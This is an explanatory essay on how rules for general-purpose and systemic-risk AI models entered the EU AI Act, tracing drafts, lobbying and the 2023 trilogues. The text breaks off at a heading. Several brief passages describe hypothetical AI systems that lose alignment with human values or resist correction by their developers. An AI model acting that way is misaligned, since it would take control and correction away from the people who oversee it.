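# How catastrophic-risk rules for general-purpose AI entered the EU AI Act

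## The AI Act as first designed: product safety and fundamental rights

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024. Most of the Act treats AI systems much as EU law treats machinery, toys and medical devices, in that a company must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it. Unlike most older product laws, the Act uses those requirements to protect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, as well as their health and safety.

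A smaller set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A 2025 Code of Practice lists loss of human control over a model among these risks. The 2021 draft contained no rules for general-purpose models because of how the Commission designed it.

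### How the EU makes a law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. It sends its draft to the Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and to the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit. Each of the two works out its own amendments, and the law passes only when both adopt the same text. To reach one, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions known as trilogues. The Commission has no formal say over the outcome there, but it supplies technical support and remains influential. (The European Council, despite its name, is a separate body. In it the heads of state and government set the EU's political direction, and it does not legislate.)

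The Commission proposed the AI Act as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to write it into their own law (Library of Congress, 2021). A regulation's numbered articles and annexes are binding. The recitals, numbered paragraphs that come before the articles, give the lawmakers' reasons. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but a recital alone creates no obligations. Much of the later argument over general-purpose models depended on whether a given sentence was in an article or a recital.

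### The product-safety model

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power to do so. They give it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but they do give it a broad power over trade between member states. The European Commission rested the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures for "the establishment and functioning of the internal market". In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Commission argued that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and that common rules would keep divergent national laws from splitting the market and leaving companies unsure which law applied to them. For the Act's restrictions on live facial recognition and similar techniques in policing, the Commission added a second legal basis, Article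 16 of the treaty, which covers personal data.

Because an internal market law has to regulate something that circulates in that market, the Commission treated the AI system as a product and used the New Legislative Framework, the common template for many EU product laws.

Under this template, most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a product and sells it under its own name. The provider first defines the product's intended purpose, which is the use it has in mind, including the context and conditions of that use. The intended purpose determines which requirements apply. Lawmakers keep the requirements general (an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example) and leave the detail to European standards bodies, which write technical specifications. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The provider or an outside body, depending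 on the product, then checks the product against the requirements in a conformity assessment. This must happen before the provider places the product on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. National authorities then monitor the market and can order a product withdrawn.

Placing a product on the market therefore normally triggers the duties. The provider has to prepare during development, but the law ordinarily does not cover a product that never leaves the laboratory. This makes sense for toys, because a toy that is still in the workshop does not harm children. As Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, the adopted Act also expressly excludes systems intended purely for scientific research.

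### How a product rule protects a right

An employer might buy software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, then interview the top ten. If the developers trained the software on the past hiring decisions of a firm that had mostly hired men, it may rank women lower. This would harm women's right not to be discriminated against, but classical product-safety law does little to address such harm because nobody is physically injured.

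The 2021 proposal classed the software as high-risk because its intended purpose, screening applicants, was on a list of sensitive uses. The provider had to run a risk-management process, examine the training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and write instructions for the employer. The software had to record its operation, be suitably accurate and robust, and allow a person to oversee it and override its rankings. For a hiring tool, the provider carried out the conformity assessment itself. It then had to sign a declaration, attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles, and enter the system in an EU database before selling it.

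This made non-discrimination partly a matter of product quality. The advantage is that the provider must look for bias before it affects any applicant, whereas a victim who sues under older law must first suspect discrimination and then prove it. The drawback is that the proposal dealt with the provider, the employer and the authorities, and gave the rejected applicant no right to complain under it. Existing anti-discrimination and data-protection law still applied, and the Commission presented its proposal as a complement to that law.

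A provider's duties depended on which tier its system fell into. The Commission's top tier was a short list of prohibited practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. Most of the text dealt with the second tier, high-risk systems. Some of these were safety parts of products that EU law already regulated, such as machines or medical devices. Others had listed uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and the courts. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. The third tier carried only transparency duties, so that people would know when they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Everything else stayed unregulated, although the Library of Congress noted that providers could choose to follow the high-risk rules.

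In this scheme, "risk" means the chance that a system, put to a particular use, will harm the health, safety or rights of the people it affects, a narrower meaning than in debates about catastrophe. The European Commission described its approach as limited to the minimum necessary requirements and directed at concrete situations where concern was already justified or could reasonably be anticipated in the near future. It also promised a framework that could adapt as the technology changed, but the main tool for this was a power to add uses to the high-risk list, and only within the eight areas already on it. The Commission could have added a new kind of hiring software, for example, but it had no comparable power to add a model on the basis of its capabilities.

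### Models without a fixed purpose

Such models already existed by April 2021. In 2020, the American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model trained on a very large body of text. Customers could use it to write advertisements, answer questions or summarise documents, and nothing prevented them from using it to rank CVs.

The proposal was a poor fit for a product of this kind in two ways. First, it regulated AI systems, meaning complete products, whereas a model is only one component of a system, along with the interface and conventional software. Second, it sorted systems by intended purpose. The legal definition allowed that purpose to be general, but the high-risk list contained only specific uses. If a provider offered its system for general use and named none of the listed uses, the system would normally fall in the transparency tier or in no tier. Gstrein and colleagues likewise argue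 that general-purpose AI by definition has no specific purpose that could tie it to a risk category.

Suppose a small firm built its CV-screening tool on a model that a large company had already trained on general data. Under the proposal, the small firm would be the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties described above, because it gave the tool its purpose and name. It would have to account for bias in data that it did not collect and might never see. The large company would be only a supplier, even though it would know far more about the model and could fix a fault once for every customer.

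In recital 60, the Commission acknowledged that many parties contribute to an AI system, including the suppliers of pre-trained models. It wrote that these parties should cooperate, "as appropriate", with providers and users to enable compliance, but left the terms to contracts between the companies. The recital was not binding, and a start-up has little leverage over a large supplier. Still, the Commission's position was consistent with product law, under which the maker of a finished machine is ordinarily responsible for the parts inside it. That reasoning depends on the maker being able to choose another supplier if one refuses to share test results, so it is weaker when only a few companies can make the part.

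The gap was wider for catastrophic harm. Cooperation under recital 60 was meant to make the downstream product compliant, so it covered only the risks of the downstream use. A danger that comes from a model's general abilities, such as helping someone attack computer networks, is not tied to a single intended purpose, and no firm in the chain had a duty to look for it.

### What the expert group made of long-term risk

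The idea that AI might one day cause very large-scale harm was familiar in Brussels before the Commission began drafting the Act. In 2018 the Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, included a subsection headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

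The members prefaced it with a warning that it had proven "highly controversial" among them and that they had reached no agreement. They attached a similar notice to the chapter's whole list of critical concerns, which also covered covert identification, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. Drawing on risk analysis, the group argued that the potential harm could in some cases be very high, even though all existing AI was specific to one domain and the scenarios were speculative and perhaps very improbable. It gave three examples. Artificial consciousness could create suffering in machines. Artificial moral agents, systems that act on moral judgements of their own, could undermine human responsibility. The remaining example, the closest to what the Code of Practice now calls loss of control, was that an artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision might "lose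 alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The group recommended investing resources in reducing uncertainty about such risks.

An open consultation drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final guidelines kept a weaker version of the passage on potential longer-term concerns, which still mentions "black swans", rare events of great impact. The group moved the examples to a footnote and added there that many people consider them unrealistic. It also removed the draft's explanation of how a self-improving system might drift from human values, and it replaced the call to invest resources with a request for regular assessment of these topics.

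The change has limited significance. The guidelines were not binding, the draft carried a notice that it did not represent the Commission's official position, and the group that softened the passage had disagreed about it from the start. The European Commission's later move from ethics to legislation matters more. The Commission set four objectives: AI systems that are safe and respect fundamental rights, legal certainty for investment, effective enforcement of existing law, and a single market without fragmentation. None of the four mentions rare, very large harms.

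### Who wanted what

The Commission had consulted on its White Paper of February 2020, the policy document that preceded the proposal. Of the 1,215 contributions, 352 came from companies and business associations, 406 from individuals, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 160 from civil society, including 129 non-governmental organisations and 22 trade unions. A large majority of respondents saw gaps in the law or a need for new legislation. They disagreed about what new legislation should do, and four groups recur throughout the Act's history.

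National governments wanted both an AI industry and protection from its products. In 2017 the European Council called for a sense of urgency about AI and for high standards of data protection and digital rights. In October 2020 it asked for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk. Later that month, the Council presidency issued conclusions that linked opacity, bias and "a certain degree of unpredictability" in AI systems to fundamental rights. Governments also had an interest in keeping some restrictions loose, because they buy and use AI themselves, including in policing and border control.

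Rights organisations, such as the network European Digital Rights, work on surveillance, discrimination and the power of states and companies over individuals. They wanted firm prohibitions, and enforceable rights for the people AI is used on. Many distrusted the Commission's framing from early on. The German group AlgorithmWatch, for example, responded to the expert group's draft with a comment titled *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (2019). Gstrein and colleagues recount that, after the proposal was published, critics in civil society and academia objected that a product-safety law paid too little attention to individual and collective harms.

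Catastrophic-risk organisations focus on very large harms that are rare or unprecedented. The best known in Brussels is the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict control of self-improving systems. The expert group took the five ethical principles in its draft from a project called AI4People, which had analysed the Asilomar principles and five other sets. Legislation based on the Asilomar principles would tend to impose duties that grow with a system's capabilities, whatever use its provider declares. These organisations were few in 2021, and the proposal shows little sign of their concerns.

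Industry wanted legal certainty, one rulebook for the whole market and light duties outside the high-risk tier. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), the European technology industry's association, welcomed the proposal and recalled that it had taken part in the expert group. But companies had opposing interests on pre-trained models. A firm that builds hiring software on another company's model gains if the law makes the supplier share the work of compliance, while the supplier gains if responsibility stays with whoever chooses the use, as in the Commission's draft.

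## General-purpose AI enters the bill, 2021 to June 2023

The Council settled its position on general-purpose AI before the Parliament did. The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the government holding it chairs meetings and writes the compromise texts that the others negotiate over. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic held the presidency in turn from July 2021 to December 2022, and each handled general-purpose AI differently.

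### The Council's texts

In late 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed a clause excluding general-purpose AI from the Act, so that a company would not come under the Act merely by selling such a system. The duties would fall on a customer that turned the system into, for example, a CV-screening tool. The Commission's draft would have had the same effect, but the new clause made the exclusion explicit and gave opponents a specific text to argue against.

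In the first half of 2022, the French presidency reversed course and added a new title on general-purpose AI systems, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written just after the political agreement of December 2023. The title extended some of the high-risk duties to providers whose customers put those systems to high-risk uses. In the hiring example, the large company that trained the model would have shared the compliance work with the small firm that built the screening tool.

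The Czech presidency kept this idea and brought the Council to a formal negotiating position on 6 December 2022. The ministers agreed that certain high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI, but left the details to an implementing act, a secondary rule that the Commission would adopt later under the supervision of national representatives. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, this avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging. There was also a practical reason to wait, because the Act required providers of high-risk systems to choose training data that suited the intended purpose, and nobody had worked out what that meant for a model with no specific intended purpose. Until the Commission acted, however, the developers' new duties would have remained undefined.

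The Council's text also let a provider avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in the terms on which it offered its system. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and a provider that learned of misuse had to act on it. Even so, a company could easily add "not for recruitment, policing or credit scoring" to its usage policy and pass much of the burden back to the customer.

Developers' ability to avoid the Council's duties made little difference to catastrophic harm, because the duties applied only to uses on the high-risk list. If an amateur could use a model to learn how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the Council's text would have imposed duties on the developer only if customers might also use the model for a listed purpose such as hiring, and those duties would have concerned its use in hiring.

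### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers adopted their position. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity took EU legislators by surprise. The underlying technology was less new. GPT-3 had been out for more than two years, and the Council had been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year.

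ChatGPT, however, undermined the earlier texts' assumption that a downstream firm would give the model a purpose, offer it to the public and take responsibility for it. OpenAI both developed the model and ran the finished service, which people used for homework, legal research, programming and many other purposes. This made it harder to argue that the developer merely supplied a component.

Lawyers and officials now argued over how far up the supply chain the law should reach. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) describes one camp that wanted to regulate only the products that reach the market, and another that wanted to regulate the whole production chain, by analogy with telecommunications law, which covers wholesale access to networks as well as customer contracts.

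The Council had just settled its position, but the Parliament was still writing its own, so it could take ChatGPT and the public debate that followed into account without reopening an agreed text. Gstrein and colleagues call the Parliament's text of June 2023 the first version of the Act to take full account of general-purpose AI.

### Who asked for coverage, and why

The Future of Life Institute, a catastrophic-risk organisation, had been asking EU lawmakers since 2021 to cover general-purpose AI. Much of its case in Brussels rested on two arguments that did not depend on catastrophe: the imbalance between small European firms and their large, mostly American suppliers, and the way a flaw in one model reappears in every product built on it.

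The institute stated its more alarming concerns in an open letter in March 2023. It called on AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It warned of misinformation and of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans, as The Jerusalem Post reported. Within weeks, according to TNW, more than 26,000 people had signed the letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the businessman Elon Musk and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

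In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of large technology companies, led a statement against exempting general-purpose AI from the Act. The signatories argued that the law had to cover development as well as the final application, because developers' choices about data and design had already caused harm. They wanted a broad definition that went beyond chatbots, and they objected to any rule that let a developer avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer, as the Council's text came close to doing.

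The two camps agreed on the central demand that the law should place duties on the developer, however its customers used the model. Both also wanted the category defined broadly. Gstrein and colleagues note that the Future of Life Institute, in a later position paper, recommended that "general-purpose AI systems" should include foundation models and generative AI.

Both groups pointed to defects that spread from one model to many products, but they differed in what they feared most and in what they wanted beyond the Act. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, signed the AI Now statement. She had also publicly criticised the pause letter, which she said drew attention to hypothetical dangers and away from harms that companies were already causing. So a person could reject the catastrophic-risk organisations' view of the dangers and still want the same article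 in the Act. This helped the Parliament, which could write rules for developers without choosing between the two views.

The large American developers resisted. OpenAI argued to EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft likewise wanted the strictest duties to fall on the company that chose a high-risk use. This position followed the logic of product law and also suited their business. Its weakness was that a customer cannot inspect or test a model as thoroughly as the company that built it.

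### The Parliament's reply to the pause letter

Twelve members of the European Parliament (MEPs) answered the letter in April 2023 with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They included Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, who led the Parliament's work on the Act as its co-rapporteurs. The others ranged from the Greens to the conservatives, and most were shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for their political groups.

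The MEPs shared "some of the concerns" in the letter but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause. They accepted what they took to be its core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention, and warned that inaction could widen the gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it". They described the AI Act as a tool for specific high-risk uses and concluded that powerful general-purpose systems needed a complementary set of rules, which they promised to write within the Act.

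Outside the bill, they asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on very powerful AI, and asked AI laboratories to "maintain control over the evolution of the artificial intelligence they are building". The request to laboratories concerned a risk close to what the Code of Practice now calls loss of control, but it was only a request in a political statement.

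It is hard to establish how much the letter influenced the bill. A working draft dated 14 April, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), already contained a full article on the developers of "foundational models" and marked its changes against an earlier version, so the negotiators had begun drafting before they published their reply. The letter probably helped them defend the rules as urgent, but ChatGPT was the more immediate stimulus.

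### Article 28b, duty by duty

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file. The new Article 28b placed duties on providers of "foundation models". The position defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. This is roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose AI model.

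The provider had to comply before making the model available on the market or putting it into service, whether it sold the model alone, built it into a product, ran it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, contains the following duties.

Before and throughout development, the provider had to identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and show through design, testing and analysis that it had done so. The duty did not depend on an intended purpose. For the first time in the Act's history, a developer would have to assess the risks its model posed to people in general, not only those it posed in a particular product.

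The April draft required providers to identify and reduce risks "with the involvement of independent experts". The adopted version instead required "appropriate methods" and gave the involvement of independent experts as an example, so a provider could have argued that its own staff were enough. Recital 60h suggests why the Parliament softened the wording. There, the Parliament observed that expertise in checking such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed, so it expected to rely partly on the industry's internal assessments.

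After development, the provider had to document the risks it could not mitigate and, when registering the model in the EU database, explain why. The text set no level of remaining risk that would bar a model from the market. A company could in principle have found a serious danger, recorded it accurately and released the model, unless an authority objected under another provision.

Article 28b also required providers to design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life, and to assess these by suitable methods, such as model evaluation with independent experts and extensive testing. Providers could use only datasets they had checked for suitable sources and possible biases. They also had to reduce energy use and waste once the relevant standards existed, run a quality management system, and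 register the model in an EU database.

Several duties were meant to help small firms that build on a large company's model. The model's developer had to write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for its business customers, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years. A separate article made unfair contract terms non-binding if a supplier had imposed them on a small company or start-up. With this article, the Parliament addressed small firms' weak bargaining position, which the Commission's recital 60 had left to private contracts. Developers of models for generative AI also had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used in training.

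Some requirements in the April draft were removed before the vote. Developers would have had to run "know your business customer" checks throughout a model's life. Customers would have had to identify themselves and certify that they would use the model lawfully, and developers would have checked random samples of customers to see how they were using it. Developers would also have had to notify a national authority of any serious incident they identified. The checks could have helped detect both discriminatory hiring tools and attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks, but they would also have involved developers in policing their customers, at considerable expense.

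### Whether the text covered catastrophe

Article 28b named neither catastrophe nor loss of control. The question is whether its general terms would have covered them.

The words "health" and "safety" set no upper limit on harm, so they would have covered a risk of killing thousands of people as well as a defect that injured one. The harder condition was that the risk be "reasonably foreseeable", though some dangers would have met it easily. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* lists risks that OpenAI described in its documentation for GPT-4, including cybersecurity, the proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons, and "potential for risky emergent behaviors". A developer can hardly call a risk unforeseeable after describing it in its own publication. A company would have had much more room to argue that a danger nobody had yet observed, such as a model that resists correction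 by its developers, was unforeseeable.

The term in Article 28b closest to loss of control is "corrigibility". In AI safety research, it means that a system accepts correction or shutdown by its operators and does not work against them. With that meaning, Article 28b, written a year before the Act was adopted and two years before the Code of Practice, would have obliged developers to keep their models under human control. But neither the article nor the recital that repeats the term explains it, and a court might have taken it to mean only that a developer can repair errors. Under Recital 60h, internal assessments should aim at "sufficient technical understanding and control over the model", which gives the stricter reading some support. The recital does not mention the possibility of a model acting against its developer.

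The Parliament also gave a proposed AI Office two tasks that pointed towards larger risks. In this version the Office was an independent EU body, not the part of the Commission that it later became. It could issue opinions on several topics, including "emerging systemic threats" from AI, which appeared in the same line as European competitiveness and digital skills. It also had to set thresholds for what counted as a "large training run", monitor known instances and report on them every year. The April draft had defined such a run as one that needed computing resources above a very high threshold. Developers had no additional duties when they carried one out, so in June 2023 the amount of computation used in training mattered only for monitoring.

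In July 2023 Benifei was asked about the warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI posed a risk of extinction. He replied that such risks existed and that people should neither underestimate nor "over-debate" them, but he said the law was about everyday life: "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios." *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) reports that he named biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing, defamatory deepfakes and discrimination in hiring as the law's targets. Three months earlier he had signed the appeal to laboratories to keep control of their AI. The two statements are compatible, but they suggest that he saw control as a matter for companies and summits, and the Act as a law about present harms. If a duty in the Act covered catastrophic risk, it would have been mainly because the Parliament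 had written the duty broadly.

The duties were broad, so they applied equally to a start-up with a modest image model and to OpenAI with GPT-4. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, welcomed the new obligations but considered them short on detail and potentially too burdensome. It argued that applying all of them to every provider was unnecessary and might entrench leading firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People worried about catastrophe had a different reason to dislike the uniform duties, since a rule light enough for a start-up to follow may require too little of the companies with the most capable models.

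Much of Article 28b survived in altered form. The general duty to identify and reduce risks became a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55 of the adopted Act, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Article 55 also kept the requirements for cybersecurity and model evaluation, which now includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It restored the duty to report serious incidents, which the Parliament had dropped after the April draft. The duties to provide documentation to authorities and business customers and to summarise training content went into Article 53, which covers general-purpose models more widely. The duty to register each model in the EU database did not survive, and Article 55 has no requirement for corrigibility. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, an academic comparison of the adopted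 law with earlier proposals, counts 31 requirements for developers, only one of which obliges them to disclose information to the public.

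## The negotiations that created the systemic-risk category, June to December 2023

When the trilogues began in June 2023, the Parliament and the Council held positions on general-purpose AI that were hard to combine. The Parliament's Article 28b applied the same duties to all developers of foundation models, while the duties in the Council's text depended on high-risk uses. Neither institution had proposed a separate category for the most capable models. Spain, which held the Council presidency from July, negotiated for the member states. Negotiators added this category in the closing months, and *EU reaches deal on the AI Act*, a summary of the agreement by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists it among the "genuinely new items".

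### The extinction statement and the first tiers

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the Parliament on 13 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, had published the statement in May, and hundreds of AI developers and academics had signed it.

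Her proposals were much milder than the quotation. She asked for the AI Act to be adopted quickly, suggested an international expert panel modelled on the one that assesses climate science, and offered start-ups time on European supercomputers. She also wanted AI companies to commit voluntarily to the Act's principles before it came into force. She did not propose a tier of models or any new duty for their developers. The speech shows that the fear of extinction had reached the head of the Commission, but it is weak evidence that this fear produced the new category.

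The Commission raised the idea of tiers less than three weeks later, at the trilogue meetings of 2 and 3 October. This account is third-hand, since Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) quotes a newsletter that quotes the French news service Contexte. According to Contexte, the Commission suggested orally that all foundation-model developers follow best practices such as documentation and testing. Developers of models with a significant impact would face further duties, such as evaluations or outside audits. The threshold was still unclear, though one source said size could be a criterion. On 6 October, Bloomberg's *Biggest AI Systems Poised for Stricter Set of EU Rules* (2023) reported that negotiators had given the plan preliminary backing, hoping to address concerns about models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups.

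For a time the plan had three categories. Benzinga's *EU's Historic AI Regulation Proposal Could Pave the Way for Responsible AI* describes a basic category for all foundation models; one for "very capable" models, to be identified by the computing power used to train them; and one for widely used general-purpose systems, to be identified by their number of users. After the trilogue of 24 October, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), negotiators reportedly agreed on stricter duties for "high-impact" models under a new AI Office in the Commission, but had not yet settled what made a model high-impact.

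### The objections, and the paper of three governments

The agreement held for about two weeks. On 10 November the talks deadlocked because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models (Bareis, 2023). Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

They rejected a two-tier approach and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to write a model card describing how its model works, what it can do and its limits. A card might cover the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, studies of bias, and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke its code. There would be no sanctions at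 first. The EU could introduce them later, after an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches.

The governments' main argument was that the AI Act regulates applications. They wrote that risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Google had argued similarly in an October lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). Google wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, with a separate code of practice for the most advanced models. It also warned against "hasty and substantive changes" without proper assessment. This warning had some merit, because the tiers appeared more than two years after the Commission published its impact assessment.

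In reply, the Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act Foundation Models From Gridlock to Go Ahead* argued that some risks arise while a company develops a model and can be inherent to it, so a small firm building on the model may be unable to remove them. This argument is even stronger for catastrophic harm, which need not depend on any declared use. Google came close to conceding the point when it objected to counting users. It wrote that even a model with few users might have large-scale consequences, because "the a priori presence of harmful capabilities" drives the risk.

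The other main objection was about the rules' effect on European companies. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded earlier that year, complained loudly about the compliance burden, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's research centre on foundation models. The three governments wanted European firms to emerge in what they called the global race of AI. Digital Watch's *Tripartite Accord* reports that Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, wanted the Act to regulate only the use of AI so that Europe could compete globally.

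Supporters of the tiers could answer that a tier for the largest models would spare most European firms. Mistral 7B, the start-up's first model, which Google cited as an example of surprising performance at a small size, would have fallen far below any threshold aimed at GPT-4. The objection still had some force, because a start-up that hopes to compete with OpenAI has to plan for the models it will train next. But according to The Decoder, the governments also feared that a code binding only the large, mostly American providers would reduce trust in smaller European ones and lose them customers. If so, obligations could help European firms attract customers as well as burden them.

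Google's paper also criticized the use of computing power to measure risk. Computing power is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or calculations with decimal numbers, performed during training. Two models trained with the same number of FLOP would pose different risks if only one company checked its data for bias and kept testing for safety. Better training methods also allow developers to reach the same performance with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models. Google preferred to test what a model could do, much as regulators crash-test cars without inspecting how the factory built them.

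This criticism was largely correct, but Google acknowledged that performance evaluations were "not commonly established or defined". In late 2023 developers could estimate their training compute but had no agreed test for dangerous capabilities. The negotiators settled on a presumption based on compute, which the Commission or the developer could depart from on other evidence.

### The compromise texts and the December deal

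The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, a day after the three governments' paper. It kept the tiers and introduced codes of practice for models with "systemic risks". According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, this text weakened the regulation overall. A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

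The next day the Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors its own version and assured them in a note that the provisions contained "only very limited obligations". All developers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate them, document them, respect copyright and mark AI-generated content. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to help draw up codes of practice, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A model would count as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Before the final trilogue, Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* reported that France still opposed tough rules and that other governments were somewhat more flexible.

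The draft under negotiation on 6 December, which later leaked as *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, had moved mostly toward the Parliament's position. It lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and added adversarial testing to the duties of the upper tier. Developers would now have to assess risks from a model's release and use and also from its development, an earlier stage than product law usually covers. The Commission would change the threshold through delegated acts, which the Parliament can block, instead of implementing acts, over which national governments have more control. But the duties of the lower tier became lighter, because only models with systemic risk still had to undergo evaluation. The number of business users also no longer placed a model in the upper tier automatically.

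The last session began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. Within 22 hours the negotiators had agreed on the rules for general-purpose AI, and Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The law kept the binding duties that France, Germany and Italy had wanted to replace with codes, and the codes became a way to comply with those duties.

The negotiators returned on Friday to discuss prohibited practices and national security, and reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December. The Council got more of what it wanted on these subjects. The Parliament gave up its full ban on live biometric identification and accepted exceptions for purposes such as preventing terrorist attacks and finding suspects of listed serious crimes. The same deal secured duties on the most capable models and weakened a prohibition that mattered greatly to rights organisations,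 although the order of the agenda does not prove that the Parliament traded one for the other.

### Where the parts came from

With little time left, the negotiators borrowed from existing EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which covers online platforms, has two levels of duties, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains. All platforms owe general duties of care, and very large platforms and search engines must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The AI compromise likewise combined transparency duties for all general-purpose models with risk duties for the most capable. A version of the October Bloomberg story in Gulf News had already compared the tiers to the DSA.

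The presidency's draft of 28 November tied the two laws together more closely. If a very large platform built a model into its service, the platform's DSA duties would cover the model, and the authorities would presume that the corresponding AI Act duties were fulfilled unless there was a significant systemic risk that the DSA did not address. This scheme works well for a recommendation algorithm that spreads false election news, but not for a model that helps someone design a weapon, because the DSA concerns what platforms do with content.

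The right to contest a classification came from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the 2022 law on "gatekeepers", the companies that control access to important online markets. A company that meets the DMA's thresholds can argue to the Commission that it exceptionally should not count as a gatekeeper, as Apple did for iMessage and Microsoft did for its Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service. A platform that disputes its designation under the Digital Services Act must instead go to court, as Amazon and Zalando did.

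Under the AI Act compromise, a developer had to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria. The developer could attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, because of its specific characteristics, presented no systemic risk, and the Commission could reject them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that the negotiators may have included this right to object because so little was known about the risks of such models. The figure of 10,000 business users in the November draft also matches one of the Digital Markets Act's thresholds for gatekeepers.

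The compute threshold had no precedent in EU law. The same analysis connects it to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* described one simple way to identify models that might have dangerous capabilities before anyone could test for them, which was to treat any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous enough to regulate. In October the US government used the same figure in an executive order that required developers to report on large training runs. The Spanish presidency could have taken 10^26 from either source.

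### Why 10^25

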